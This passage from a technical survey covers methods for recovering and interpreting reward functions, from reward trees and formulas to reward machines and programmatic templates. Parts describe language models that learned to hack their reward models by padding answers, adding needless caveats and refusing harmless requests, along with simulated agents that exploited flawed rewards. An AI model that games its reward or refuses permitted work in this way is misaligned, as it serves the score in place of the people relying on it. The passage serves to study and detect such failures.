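where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential cancels out of this expression. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, so it ignores scale and runs from 0 to 1. In the maze, a reward learned from preference comparisons was 0.07 from the true reward, and two learned by adversarial IRL were 0.57 and 0.78 away. In a second maze with the wall moved, policies trained on these rewards had returns of −5.0, −22.7 and −29.0, so the distance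 predicted which rewards would transfer. But the result depends on the transitions chosen. A reward built to deceive the measure, with a false goal in a rarely visited spot, was only 0.02 away when the transitions came from random exploration, and 0.40 away when they also included an expert's. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC evaluates networks on transitions unlike their training data, where their outputs are inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance doesn't limit the worst-case loss, as they define it, and proposed a family of distances that do.

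### Rewards recovered from language models

In a language model, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model's probability for each token. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on demonstrations, which are answers written by people or by stronger models, by making the demonstrated tokens more probable. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that this is already a form of IRL. Fine-tuning maximises the total log-probability of the demonstrated tokens, as maximum causal entropy IRL does, so ln π(a | s) can again be read as Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding a token always leads to the same next text, so without discounting Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Putting the two together gives

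ln π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The last two terms are potential shaping, with V as the potential. The log-probability of each token is therefore a shaped version of the reward, and anyone who can run the model can compute it.

The log-probability of an answer under the fine-tuned model makes a poor training signal by itself. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a short answer tends to score higher than a long one. Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability doubled in the second half of training gets a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, and one whose probability halved gets about −0.69. In their example, a worker earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. When they changed the 1.2 in a correct calculation to 2.2, the altered digit got a low reward.

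Li and colleagues then trained four models further on this reward, using the same 100,000 prompts as before. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the new answers over the fine-tuned model's in 55 to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the subtraction, it chose the new answers in 40 to 51%.

These results show that the reward is useful, but not that it captures what the demonstrators wanted. The derivation turns any set of token probabilities into a reward, so the model's mistakes become part of the reward too. Li and colleagues prove that an improvement on the recovered reward carries over to the true one, minus a shortfall of up to 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum length of an answer. With a maximum of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, the shortfall can reach 10 units, so the guarantee is weak for long answers. The token scores also show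 where an answer earns credit, but not why.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) comes closer to showing why an answer scores well, because it restricts the reward to eight named properties of the answer, including its length, its topics and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple statistical model learns to separate demonstrations from the language model's own answers, and its score serves as the reward. In one experiment, the coefficients showed that longer answers scored higher, and training on this fixed reward raised the average length from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the researchers refitted the reward to the language model's latest answers during training, the length stayed near 648 tokens, and the trained model won 86% of comparisons against the original, compared with 58% under the fixed reward. This is retuning, since the demonstrations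 never changed. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, and another language model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would recover human aims.

### Decomposing a reconstructed reward

A language model trained on a reward model may learn to exploit the reward model's flaws (reward hacking), for instance by padding its answers. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find such flaws without access to the reward model, using only the language model's answers from before and after training.

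Their method first reconstructs the reward. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the trained model and four from the original. It then trains a new network to score all five so that the Boltzmann formula gives the trained model's answer a high probability. If the original training scaled each answer's probability in proportion to the exponential of its reward, the scores recover that reward up to a constant for each prompt.

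The next step divides the score into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features too, though here a network finds them and nobody has named them in advance. Because the score is a weighted sum of the last activations, it can also be written as

reward ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + c,

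where fᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the answer, most of them zero, and ωᵢ is its fixed effect on the reward. A pattern with ω = 0.4 and strength 3 adds 1.2 points, for example. Beigi and colleagues then take a few hundred known cases of hacking and flag every pattern that adds to the reward there and whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

They tested the reconstruction on five reward models they could query directly. The rank correlation between reconstructed and actual rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that it was always at least 0.89. They also retrained the original model on each reconstructed reward. GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of the model they were trying to explain in 46 to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

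The method flagged 22 patterns for padded answers, in four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and list-like filler. Across three kinds of hacking, the flagged part of the reward ranked a hacked answer above an ordinary one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 58 to 79% for the reward model's own score or a simple rule such as length. Penalising the flagged patterns in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

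There is good evidence that the reconstructed reward reproduces the behaviour and that the flagged patterns matter, since penalising them had the expected effect. There is weaker evidence that the patterns are named correctly. GPT-4o named each pattern by summarising the 100 passages in which the pattern was strongest, and all the passages came from hacked answers. A summary of padded text is likely to mention padding whatever the pattern responds to. A stricter test would check whether a name predicts where its pattern appears in new text. The patterns were also found in the reconstruction network, which might rank answers as the trained model does but using different features. Because the method needs examples of hacking, it is of limited use against kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed.

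Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders directly to reward models, which avoids the reconstruction. *SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related patterns in an existing reward model and tests them by corrupting or cleaning up preference data with their help. *SteerRM* (2026) suppresses patterns that respond to an answer's formatting, without retraining the model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so every score comes from a small number of patterns.

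### Using a model's internal features as the reward

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use a concept inside a language model to build a reward, rather than explaining a finished one. They choose the concept in advance and detect it with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and gives the probability that some statement about the text is true. They aimed to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

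A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked Gemma's claims by web search, and the probes learned to predict those verdicts from Gemma's activations. One probe finds factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma must keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or correction deals with the error, and their estimates are the main part of the reward. The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its score just by changing its activations.

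The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unprompted. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing an answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The system used the best of 32 attempts at each correction. It caught 56% of hallucinations, and of those it fixed 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the reward for the first 300 training steps costs about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for having Gemini check every correction.

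This reward is readable in one respect, since its main part is the probability that a correction has resolved an error. It is much less clear how the probes arrive at that probability. Maps of the tokens that most affect the probes show more weight on names and relations in good corrections and on punctuation in a failed one. This pattern is plausible, but the maps were not a test of how the probes work. Prasad and colleagues distinguish between finding a concept in a model's activations and showing that the model uses it, and their main results only require finding the concept.

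Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers, so any consistent error in its judgement would count as success in the headline figure. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this. They also acknowledge that with longer training a model might learn to write text that satisfies the probes without being true. They saw no sign of this in 360 steps, and the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious.

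## Rewards built from weighted features, decision trees and formulas

An analyst can avoid having to explain a neural network by restricting the learning algorithm to readable rewards, such as weighted sums of named features, small decision trees or short formulas. The analyst can then read the learned reward itself and doesn't need a separate explanation that might misrepresent it. However, the true reward may not have the permitted form, in which case the algorithm returns the closest reward that does.

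### What a weight means

The weighted sum is the oldest of these forms, and its weights are easy to misread because their size depends on the features' units. The commuter's penalty of 0.5 per minute of travel is the same as 30 per hour. Analysts often rescale features to make the weights comparable, for instance by dividing each feature by its range. If the commuter's routes differ by at most 2 minutes, the rescaled weight on time is 0.5 × 2 = 1, well below the 2.39 for quiet. Adding a 24-minute route widens the range to 20 minutes and raises the weight on time to 10, although the commuter's tastes have not changed. The exchange rate of about 4.8 minutes of travel for a quiet trip stays the same under any rescaling, so it is safer to report than a ranking of features by importance.

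Features that always occur together cause a worse problem. Suppose the park path is green as well as quiet, and greenery has its own weight w₃. With w₁ fixed at 0.5, the ten mornings now determine only the sum w₂ + w₃ = 2.39. The council then opens a noisy 6-minute path through another park. The commuter will choose it over the road 80% of the time if greenery accounts for the whole 2.39, and 27% of the time if quiet does. A fitting procedure that penalises the squares of the weights will give each about 1.2, and this equal split could be mistaken for a finding although it comes from the penalty.

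### Teaching features one at a time

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) write in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* that even experts struggle to list every relevant feature in advance. In their example, a person wants a robot arm to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. From one demonstration, a neural network might just as easily learn to reward curved paths as to reward avoiding the laptop. They therefore have the person teach the robot each feature separately, before teaching it how much that feature matters.

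The person does this with feature traces, which *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the arm directly above it and then moves the arm steadily away. Every earlier position in the trace should score higher than every later one, so a trace of 21 positions supplies 210 ordered pairs without the person giving any numbers. A small network learns to score positions so that the Boltzmann formula for preferences makes the order of each pair likely. A second training term pushes the scores of all starting points towards one value and those of all end points towards another, since otherwise each trace could have its own scale. The method then normalises the feature and adds it to the list, and maximum-entropy IRL fits the weights to a few demonstrations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that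 traces cannot supply a reward by themselves. They define closeness to the laptop, but not whether the person wants the arm near it or far away.

The robot can also detect that a feature is missing. When someone pushes the arm off its course, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much larger, the person probably cared about a feature the robot lacks, so the robot asks for traces of it.

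Bobu and colleagues found that rewards built from features that people had taught usually generalised better than those of a network trained directly on demonstrations. In an online study with a simulated arm, novices could teach usable features, although the advantage was less clear with their features. The finished reward is readable as a weighted sum of terms that a person has named, but each term is a neural network. A name such as "closeness to the laptop" describes what the teacher meant the term to measure, so someone still has to check what the network computes. For a feature that depends on position, plotting its values around the arm is a reasonable check.

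*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) applies a similar idea to written answers. The model first scores an answer on named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness, then bases the reward on those scores. Labelling every concept in every answer would be expensive, so the method requests the labels likely to be most informative. With this method, the model learned the concepts more efficiently without becoming worse at predicting preferences.

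### Reward trees

A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "altitude matters only below 50" unless someone has already built that threshold into a feature. A decision tree can find the threshold from data. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, and the answers lead to a leaf that holds the reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, in *Reward Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with six leaves for an aircraft that has to follow a leader:

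| Distance to leader | Altitude | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Below 43.3 | 50.2 or more | 3.17 |
| Below 43.3 | Below 50.2 | 0.94 |
| 43.3 to 73.0 | 50.0 or more | 2.47 |
| 73.0 to 95.4 | 50.0 or more | 2.22 |
| 43.3 to 95.4 | Below 50.0 | 0.76 |
| 95.4 or more | Any | 1.72 |

The tree gives higher rewards for staying close and staying high. A reader can also find a fault in it without training anything. Beyond a distance of 95.4, the reward doesn't depend on altitude, so an aircraft that has dropped too low can raise its reward by falling further behind.

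*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) introduced the algorithm that grows such trees. A person watches pairs of short videos and says which behaviour is better and how sure they are. The algorithm uses a normal distribution to convert each answer into a gap between the two trajectories' returns. An answer of 50% means no gap, and 80% means a gap of 0.84. The algorithm then uses least squares to find the returns, one for each trajectory, that best match all the gaps.

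The next step is to divide each return among the moments of its trajectory. Nobody has said which moments earned the approval, so the algorithm spreads the return evenly. The reward of a leaf is the average of these per-step returns over all the recorded steps that fall into it:

reward of leaf = Σᵢ nᵢ(gᵢ / Tᵢ) / Σᵢ nᵢ,

where gᵢ is the estimated return of trajectory i, Tᵢ its length and nᵢ the number of its steps in the leaf. Suppose a leaf contains 6 steps from a 10-step trajectory with a return of 20, and 2 steps from a 10-step trajectory with a return of 4. Its reward is (6 × 2 + 2 × 0.4) / 8 = 1.6.

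The tree starts as a single leaf. The algorithm tries every threshold on every feature, makes the split that most reduces the variation within leaves, and repeats this until the tree reaches a maximum size. It then removes splits one at a time until a single leaf remains. It keeps the tree from along the way with the lowest total of prediction error plus a fixed penalty for each leaf.

While an agent trains on the current tree, the algorithm collects new preferences. It tends to select trajectories whose return may be high but is still uncertain, which helps it find behaviour that the tree scores too highly. After each batch of preferences, it re-estimates the returns and updates the tree. At first, each update started from the existing tree, but Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) found in *Reward Learning with Trees* that this made poor early splits permanent. They instead regrow the tree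 from scratch at every update, and the rules still stabilise as preferences accumulate.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food and driving a small car to a goal. Each test used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of a person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's standard reward, agents trained on the trees did as well as an agent trained on that reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the comparisons, the method still worked well on the pendulum and landing tasks but failed on the maze and car tasks.

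The reason for the failure was visible in the car's tree, where some rules penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, and in most of the successful recordings the goal lay straight ahead, so driving straight had become confused with success. Spreading returns evenly contributes to such errors because it gives credit to everything that happens in a good trajectory.

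In another test, one person supplied preferences while the agent trained. When the tree stopped changing after 100 trajectories, it rewarded the spacecraft for being near the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to crash. The researchers then spread the same number of comparisons over a longer part of training. The new tree penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the landings became softer. The person's preferences hadn't changed, but the agent had started to do things that nobody had yet judged. The method fits each tree to all the preferences collected so far, so it would also have to discount old answers to track a real change in the person's preferences.

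### Aircraft handling

*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) applied reward trees to three harder tasks for a simulated fast jet: joining the straight path of another aircraft, chasing one that turns at random, and approaching a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 features, and for each task a formula generated 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories. The table gives medians of ten runs, on a scale where 0 means an agent trained on the learned reward did as well as one trained on the formula, and 1 means it did no better than random control. The new split rule chooses the split that leaves the fewest preferences wrongly predicted.

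| Task | Neural network | Tree, new split rule | Tree, original split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chase | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Land | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The trees had about 20 leaves and did only slightly worse than networks, except in the first task, where the true reward is a weighted sum of distance, closing speed and tilt. A weighted sum of those features would fit this reward exactly, but a tree can only approximate it in steps. Bewley and colleagues suspect that trees compare better with networks as the true reward becomes less linear, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

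The best tree for the chase task has 17 leaves. It uses all four features of the true reward and correctly places the altitude limit at 50, and its agent broke that limit in only 8 of 500 flights. It misses the ideal distance of 20 because its lowest distance threshold is 43.3. An analyst can also trace each reward to the evidence behind it. In a smaller version of the tree that splits only on distance and altitude, the low-altitude leaf is based on 30 recorded steps from four flights. All 49 comparisons between those flights and flights through the neighbouring leaf favoured the latter. Another leaf, in the full tree, is based on a single step and gives a high reward to an aircraft that is much too far away, so an analyst who sees this would know to distrust the leaf or ask for more preferences about it.

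Performance did not drop much with only a quarter of the data, nor did it drop much until about 20% of the answers were wrong. However, no pilots took part, and the 30 features included everything in the true rewards. Real pilots may care about something not included in those features.

### Trees with soft splits

A tree with fixed thresholds still needs someone to supply meaningful features, because a threshold on one pixel of an image is useless. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replace each threshold with a gradual split that can use the whole input. At each node, the probability of going left is

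p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w·x + b))),

where x is the input, w and b are learned, and β sets how sharp the split is. For images as complex as video-game frames, each node also contains a small image-processing network. The reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Because it changes smoothly with w and b, ordinary gradient descent can fit the whole tree to preferences at once, with no separate steps for growing and pruning.

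After training, the user can keep this soft reward or use the value of the most probable leaf, called the hard reward. Suppose a tree for balancing a pole has one leaf worth 1 and one worth 0. As the pole tips, the probability of the first leaf falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.4. The soft reward falls with it, so a learning agent gets an early signal that the pole is tipping. The hard reward stays at 1 until the probability falls below 0.5, then drops to 0. The hard reward is easier to read because it comes from a single leaf, but it gives the agent less to learn from.

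In the pole-balancing test, the tree had four leaves and took two inputs, the angle of the pole and the position of its cart. Agents trained on the hard reward got the maximum score of 200, against 191 for the soft reward and 156 for a neural network. However, the tree's splits showed a fault. They depended mostly on the angle, although the true reward also required the cart to stay on its track. In the training data, the pole nearly always fell before the cart left the track. When the cart started at the edge, the hard-reward agents scored 8, the neural-network agents 21 and agents trained on the true reward 172. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment" because it can't be detected from performance in the usual setting. They had to train and test an agent to find the same fault in the neural network.

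They also used grids in which every square showed a handwritten digit and the reward was the digit's value. With digits from 0 to 3 and a four-leaf tree, agents earned 98.1% of the best possible return on the soft reward and 95.3% on the hard one. With digits from 0 to 9 and a tree of depth four, they earned 97.3% on the soft reward, close to the neural network's 97.7%, and 92.9% on the hard one. Maps of the pixels that affected each split made the small tree fairly easy to interpret. For example, one node separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke. Kalra and Brown could not work out exactly how the larger tree sorted the digits.

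In the middle half of runs, ranked by score, the best tree did worse than a neural network on two Atari games, averaging 29 points against 49 in Breakout and 95 against 255 in Beam Rider. To read the trees, Kalra and Brown looked at the game screens that each node sent most confidently left or right. The Breakout tree rewarded screens where bricks were already gone, rather than the act of hitting one. The Beam Rider tree gave no reward for a yellow flash, which appears both when the player destroys an enemy and when the player loses a life. Agents trained on the Beam Rider tree hid at the side of the screen and never fired, as did agents trained on the network.

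The best average score in each game came from a soft reward, which supports the idea that hard rewards are too sparse for difficult tasks. But the evidence is noisy. Scores varied enormously between runs, and in one Breakout comparison the hard reward averaged 50 points and the soft one 20. An analyst could read the hard version of the tree to look for faults and train on the soft one, but the agent would then be optimising a slightly different reward from the one the analyst read.

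### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits a table of data, building it from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and cosine. Formulas can express relationships that weighted sums of the same features cannot. For instance, if quiet matters more to the commuter on long trips, the reward might be −0.5t + 0.4qt, where t is the time in minutes and q is 1 on a quiet route and 0 otherwise.

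*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, an undated draft, applies an existing program, AI Feynman, to rewards. The program fits a neural network to the data, uses it to look for symmetries and other simplifying patterns, and returns formulas that trade accuracy against length. A person chooses one of the three most accurate formulas and may edit it. The data are states already paired with rewards, so the method rewrites known or hand-labelled rewards and does not infer them from behaviour alone.

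In two navigation tasks, it recovered the true reward exactly:

r = −√((x₀ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)²),

which is minus the distance between the agent at (x₀, x₁) and the goal at (x₂, x₃). When the true reward was instead the exponential of minus that distance, the program returned 0.1 exp(cos(x₀ − x₂) + cos(x₁ − x₃)). Agents learned faster from this formula than from the true one, probably because it falls off more gently near the goal. But cosines repeat, so a point 2π (about 6.3) units from the goal along either axis gets the same reward as the goal itself. The formula is short, and its fault is still easy to miss.

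The draft also used rewards that people had sketched while watching a simulated robot arm. For a task in which the arm slides a puck to a goal, 1,000 examples yielded the plain distance formula. A larger and noisier set of 3,000 yielded

r = −23((x₀ − x₅ + x₂ − x₃)(x₁ − x₄))²,

where x₁ and x₄ are the positions of the puck and the goal along the main direction of travel. The draft interprets this as a bias of the people who labelled the data, who cared most about that direction. It may be so, but the formula has a more serious consequence. Whenever x₁ equals x₄ the reward is 0, its maximum, however far the puck is to one side.

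Another way to search is to train a recurrent neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. *A machine learning framework for uncovering stochastic nonlinear dynamics from noisy data* (2026) describes this procedure for recovering laws of motion. The network writes a batch of formulas. Each formula's score is the negative of its mean squared error on the data. Only the best 5% affect the next update, which makes formulas with above-average scores within that group more probable and the others in the group less probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try to raise the average score of all the formulas, but a search needs only one excellent formula.

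The same search would work on a table of reward labels. Without labels, it would have to score each formula by the likelihood of the observed choices. This takes little computation for the commuter's single decision but a lot for longer behaviour, because every candidate formula would need its own planning calculation. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this problem by starting from a task's sparse reward and searching for small formulas that help an agent earn it. The formulas therefore do not describe anyone's observed aims.

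### Accuracy, size and revision

The results below come from different tasks and so do not rank the four forms, but they show where each has trouble.

| Form | Accuracy | Size in the examples | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted features | Exact if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features | 22 weights for the taxi drivers | Refit the weights, or teach a missing feature |
| Reward tree | Lost 4 to 12% of the gap between random control and the true reward in the aircraft tasks | About 20 leaves | Edit a rule by hand, or regrow the tree |
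| Tree with soft splits | 93 to 98% of the best return on the digit grids; below a neural network on Atari | 4 leaves, or a depth of four | Retrain; any split may move |
| Formula | Recovered the true reward in 2 of 4 navigation tasks | One line | Easy to edit by hand; refitting may give a different formula |

Hand-editing is simplest where each part of the reward has a separate effect. An analyst who finds that the six-leaf aircraft tree does not use altitude at long range can add one rule and leave the other five leaves alone. Changing a weight affects every case in which its feature is present, and changing a constant inside a cosine can affect every case. When a reward is revised automatically, a small change in the data can produce a very different-looking reward, as the puck formula shows most clearly. Anyone comparing this year's formula with last year's to see whether a person's aims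 have changed would first need to rule out this instability.

The readability of these rewards depends on more than their size. Bewley and colleagues consider trees with about 20 leaves readily interpretable, while Kalra and Brown struggled to interpret a tree with only 15 splits and 16 leaves, because each split in their digit tree involves 784 pixel weights. A split in Bewley and colleagues' aircraft tree compares a single named feature with a threshold. For formulas, nesting matters more than length. People immediately recognise the formula for the distance between two points, even with six coordinates, but the search also produced an arccosine of a ratio of coordinates from the robot-arm data, and readers can't tell what it favours even though it fits on one line.

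People can calculate a reward by hand for larger reward functions than they can check for faults. In a balanced 20-leaf tree, calculating the reward for one state takes four or five questions, so a person could do it with a tree many times larger. Finding a gap such as the missing altitude rule requires comparing leaves, which becomes hard at a much smaller size. The size limits in this work are the researchers' own judgements, since they asked people to supply preferences or teach features but did not test whether anyone else could read the results. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) writes rewards as program code, which can name intermediate steps and so may stay readable at greater lengths.

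## Rewards written as automata and program code

The weighted sums, trees and formulas of the previous section mostly compute a reward from the present situation alone. That isn't enough for a task with stages, where the value of a situation depends on what came before. For example, reaching a locked door helps only someone who is carrying the key.

Suppose a corridor has five squares, with a key on square 1 and a locked door on square 5. A demonstrator starts on square 3, fetches the key and opens the door. The recording contains only positions: 3, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. On each of squares 2 and 3, the demonstrator goes left once and right once, so a method that infers one reward per square will find no preference for either direction. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) cites earlier experiments by Memarian and colleagues in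 which standard IRL did badly on tasks of this kind and often earned no reward. An analyst could add "has the key" to the description of each state, but only after working out that the key matters.

### Reward machines

A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, records the part of the past that affects the reward. It is an automaton with a small number of states, one of which is the start. It reads a sequence of labels, which name events such as "at the key" or "at the door". Each label moves the machine to another state or leaves it where it is, and each step pays a reward. If the machine is in state y and reads label σ, then τ(y, σ) is its next state and ρ(y, σ) is the reward. The corridor needs three states:

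| Machine state | At the key | At the door | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key (start) | Go to "has key", reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Has key | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "finished", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |
| Finished | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |

On the recorded walk, the machine moves to "has key" at the second step and gives a reward of 1 at the sixth. Someone who walks straight to the door gets no reward. The position and the machine state together determine the reward, although the position alone does not, as *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) sets out in its definitions. Ordinary planning methods therefore work again if they treat each of the 5 × 3 = 15 position–state pairs as a state. On square 3, the best move is left while the machine is in "no key" and right once it is in "has key".

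### Inferring a machine from behaviour

Earlier methods for learning reward machines, such as the one in *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), require the environment's rewards as input, but someone watching another agent sees only what it does. Topper and colleagues infer the reward machine from behaviour alone, using a Bayesian version of IRL. Each entry in their data consists of a state, an action and the sequence of labels that the demonstrator had seen by then.

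To score a candidate machine, they run each label sequence through it to find the machine state at that moment, compute the Q-values over all pairs of position and machine state, and apply the Boltzmann model. In the corridor with a discount factor of 0.9, the correct machine gives the demonstrator's first step, to the left, a Q-value of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and a step to the right 0.9⁷ = 0.48. Topper and colleagues multiply Q-values by 50 before taking exponentials, which represents a demonstrator who rarely makes mistakes, so the correct machine gives the step left a probability of over 99%. That is roughly 5,000 times the probability of about 0.02% under a machine that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with or without the key.

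With three machine states, three labels and two possible rewards, there are about 10 million ways to fill in the table, too many to score them all. Topper and colleagues therefore search with simulated annealing, which starts from a random table and changes some entries at random. The search keeps the new table if it scores better and sometimes even if it scores worse, which helps it escape local optima. Over time, it changes fewer entries and becomes less likely to keep a worse table. Topper and colleagues also give a higher prior probability to simple tables, in which most labels leave the machine in the same state and give no reward.

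They tested the method on three small grids. In one, the demonstrator delivered either weak coffee, worth 1, or strong coffee, worth 2, to an office. An agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 2.0 per episode, compared with 1.37 for the demonstrator. In the other two tasks, the agent averaged 1.0 and 0.68, compared with 1.0 and 0.55 for the demonstrator. The agent can do better because the simulated demonstrator makes mistakes, which the method treats as noise. But the analyst had to supply the labels, the number of machine states and the list of possible reward values, so the method only had to work out how to combine them.

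An agent can also do well on a machine that differs from the demonstrator's. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) studies which machines behaviour can distinguish. If the demonstrator acts differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the corridor, the demonstrator leaves square 3 to the left before visiting the key and to the right afterwards, so the machine needs at least two states. A logic solver looks for the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories, and standard IRL then fits the reward values. With limited demonstrations, some differences in behaviour will be due to chance, so a variant of the method keeps only statistically convincing differences and looks for a machine that accounts for as many of them as possible.

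Shehab and colleagues prove that their method finds a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one, provided that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy for long enough histories. A sufficient length is the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of machine states allowed. For a robot patrolling four rooms on a 16-square grid, the guarantee requires histories of 256 steps, though in practice 6 were enough. In a harder block-stacking task, the robot earned 1 per step forever if it built two arrangements in order, but if it passed through a forbidden arrangement it got a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing. After either outcome, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it moved at random. The true machine has four states, but one with three fits the behaviour equally well because the robot behaves the same way after success and failure. When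 the researchers allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted. The ambiguity described earlier for ordinary rewards therefore applies to the stages of a task as well as to the reward values.

Someone still has to define the labels. In the follow-up *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay infer the labels and the machine together by choosing which histories to ask about. They recovered both correctly on 4 × 4 grids. But the learned labels are only groups of squares, and a person has to look at the map to see that one group is the place to pick up a parcel. They describe the work as a foundational step and not yet a practical method. *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) finds sub-goals by grouping similar images from camera recordings of a task.

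### Program templates with missing numbers

Zhou and Li (2021) argue in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* that automata become hard to design and read as they grow. They write rewards as short programs, which can express a reward machine and can also count events or look back over the whole trajectory. An engineer writes the program's structure and leaves the numbers as "holes", which are filled in using demonstrations.

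Their first example is a simulated room in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The template gives separate unknown rewards for reaching the goal, unlocking the door and picking up the key, and it penalises closing the door. It also penalises dropping the key, but only if the agent hasn't yet unlocked the door.

Some reward values encourage the wrong behaviour. If picking up the key earns 1 point and dropping it loses 0.5, the agent gains half a point each time it picks the key up and drops it again, and may never go near the door. The reward that led the bicycle to ride back and forth had the same fault. The engineer can rule out such values by adding constraints to the template, for instance that no event may earn more than reaching the goal. These constraints are easy to write for a program with named parts but hard to impose on a neural network.

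Zhou and Li find the numbers with a form of adversarial IRL. In AIRL, the version that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, the discriminator, which separates demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, contains a reward f:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the demonstrator, and π is the agent's policy. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.25 and f is 0, then D = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Training raises f for steps common in the demonstrations and lowers it for steps common in the agent's behaviour. At the optimum, f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, which under the entropy model is a shaped version of the reward. So f can be used to train an agent and still mislead a reader, as the bridge example showed.

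In Zhou and Li's method, the network f only helps with the search, and the program is the result. The method repeats four steps:

1. It trains an agent on the most promising program found so far and records the agent's trajectories.
2. It draws a batch of other candidate programs by sampling values for the holes from a normal distribution.
3. It trains f to separate the demonstrations from the agent's trajectories.
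4. It shifts the normal distribution towards values that make the discriminator fail, while respecting the constraints.

With 10 demonstrations in an 8 × 8 room, agents trained with the method succeeded after less experience than agents rewarded only at the goal. GAIL, a widely used imitation method that takes its reward from a neural discriminator, ended with a return close to zero. A single demonstration was enough in this room and in a harder task with a corridor of rooms. In the hardest task, a maze of locked doors and hidden keys, performance dropped sharply with fewer than six demonstrations. The finished programs also worked in larger versions of each maze, which is consistent with their rewards referring to events rather than particular squares.

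To check how much the fitted numbers contribute, Zhou and Li filled the same templates with random numbers that satisfied the constraints. In a larger version of the key-and-door room, agents learned faster with these than with the goal reward alone, but more slowly than with the fitted numbers. In the corridor task, random numbers were worse than no template. The demonstrations therefore supplied information that the engineer's template lacked. Still, the engineer had already decided which events matter and how they relate, which is most of what a reader would want to learn from an inferred reward.

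### Language models that write the whole program

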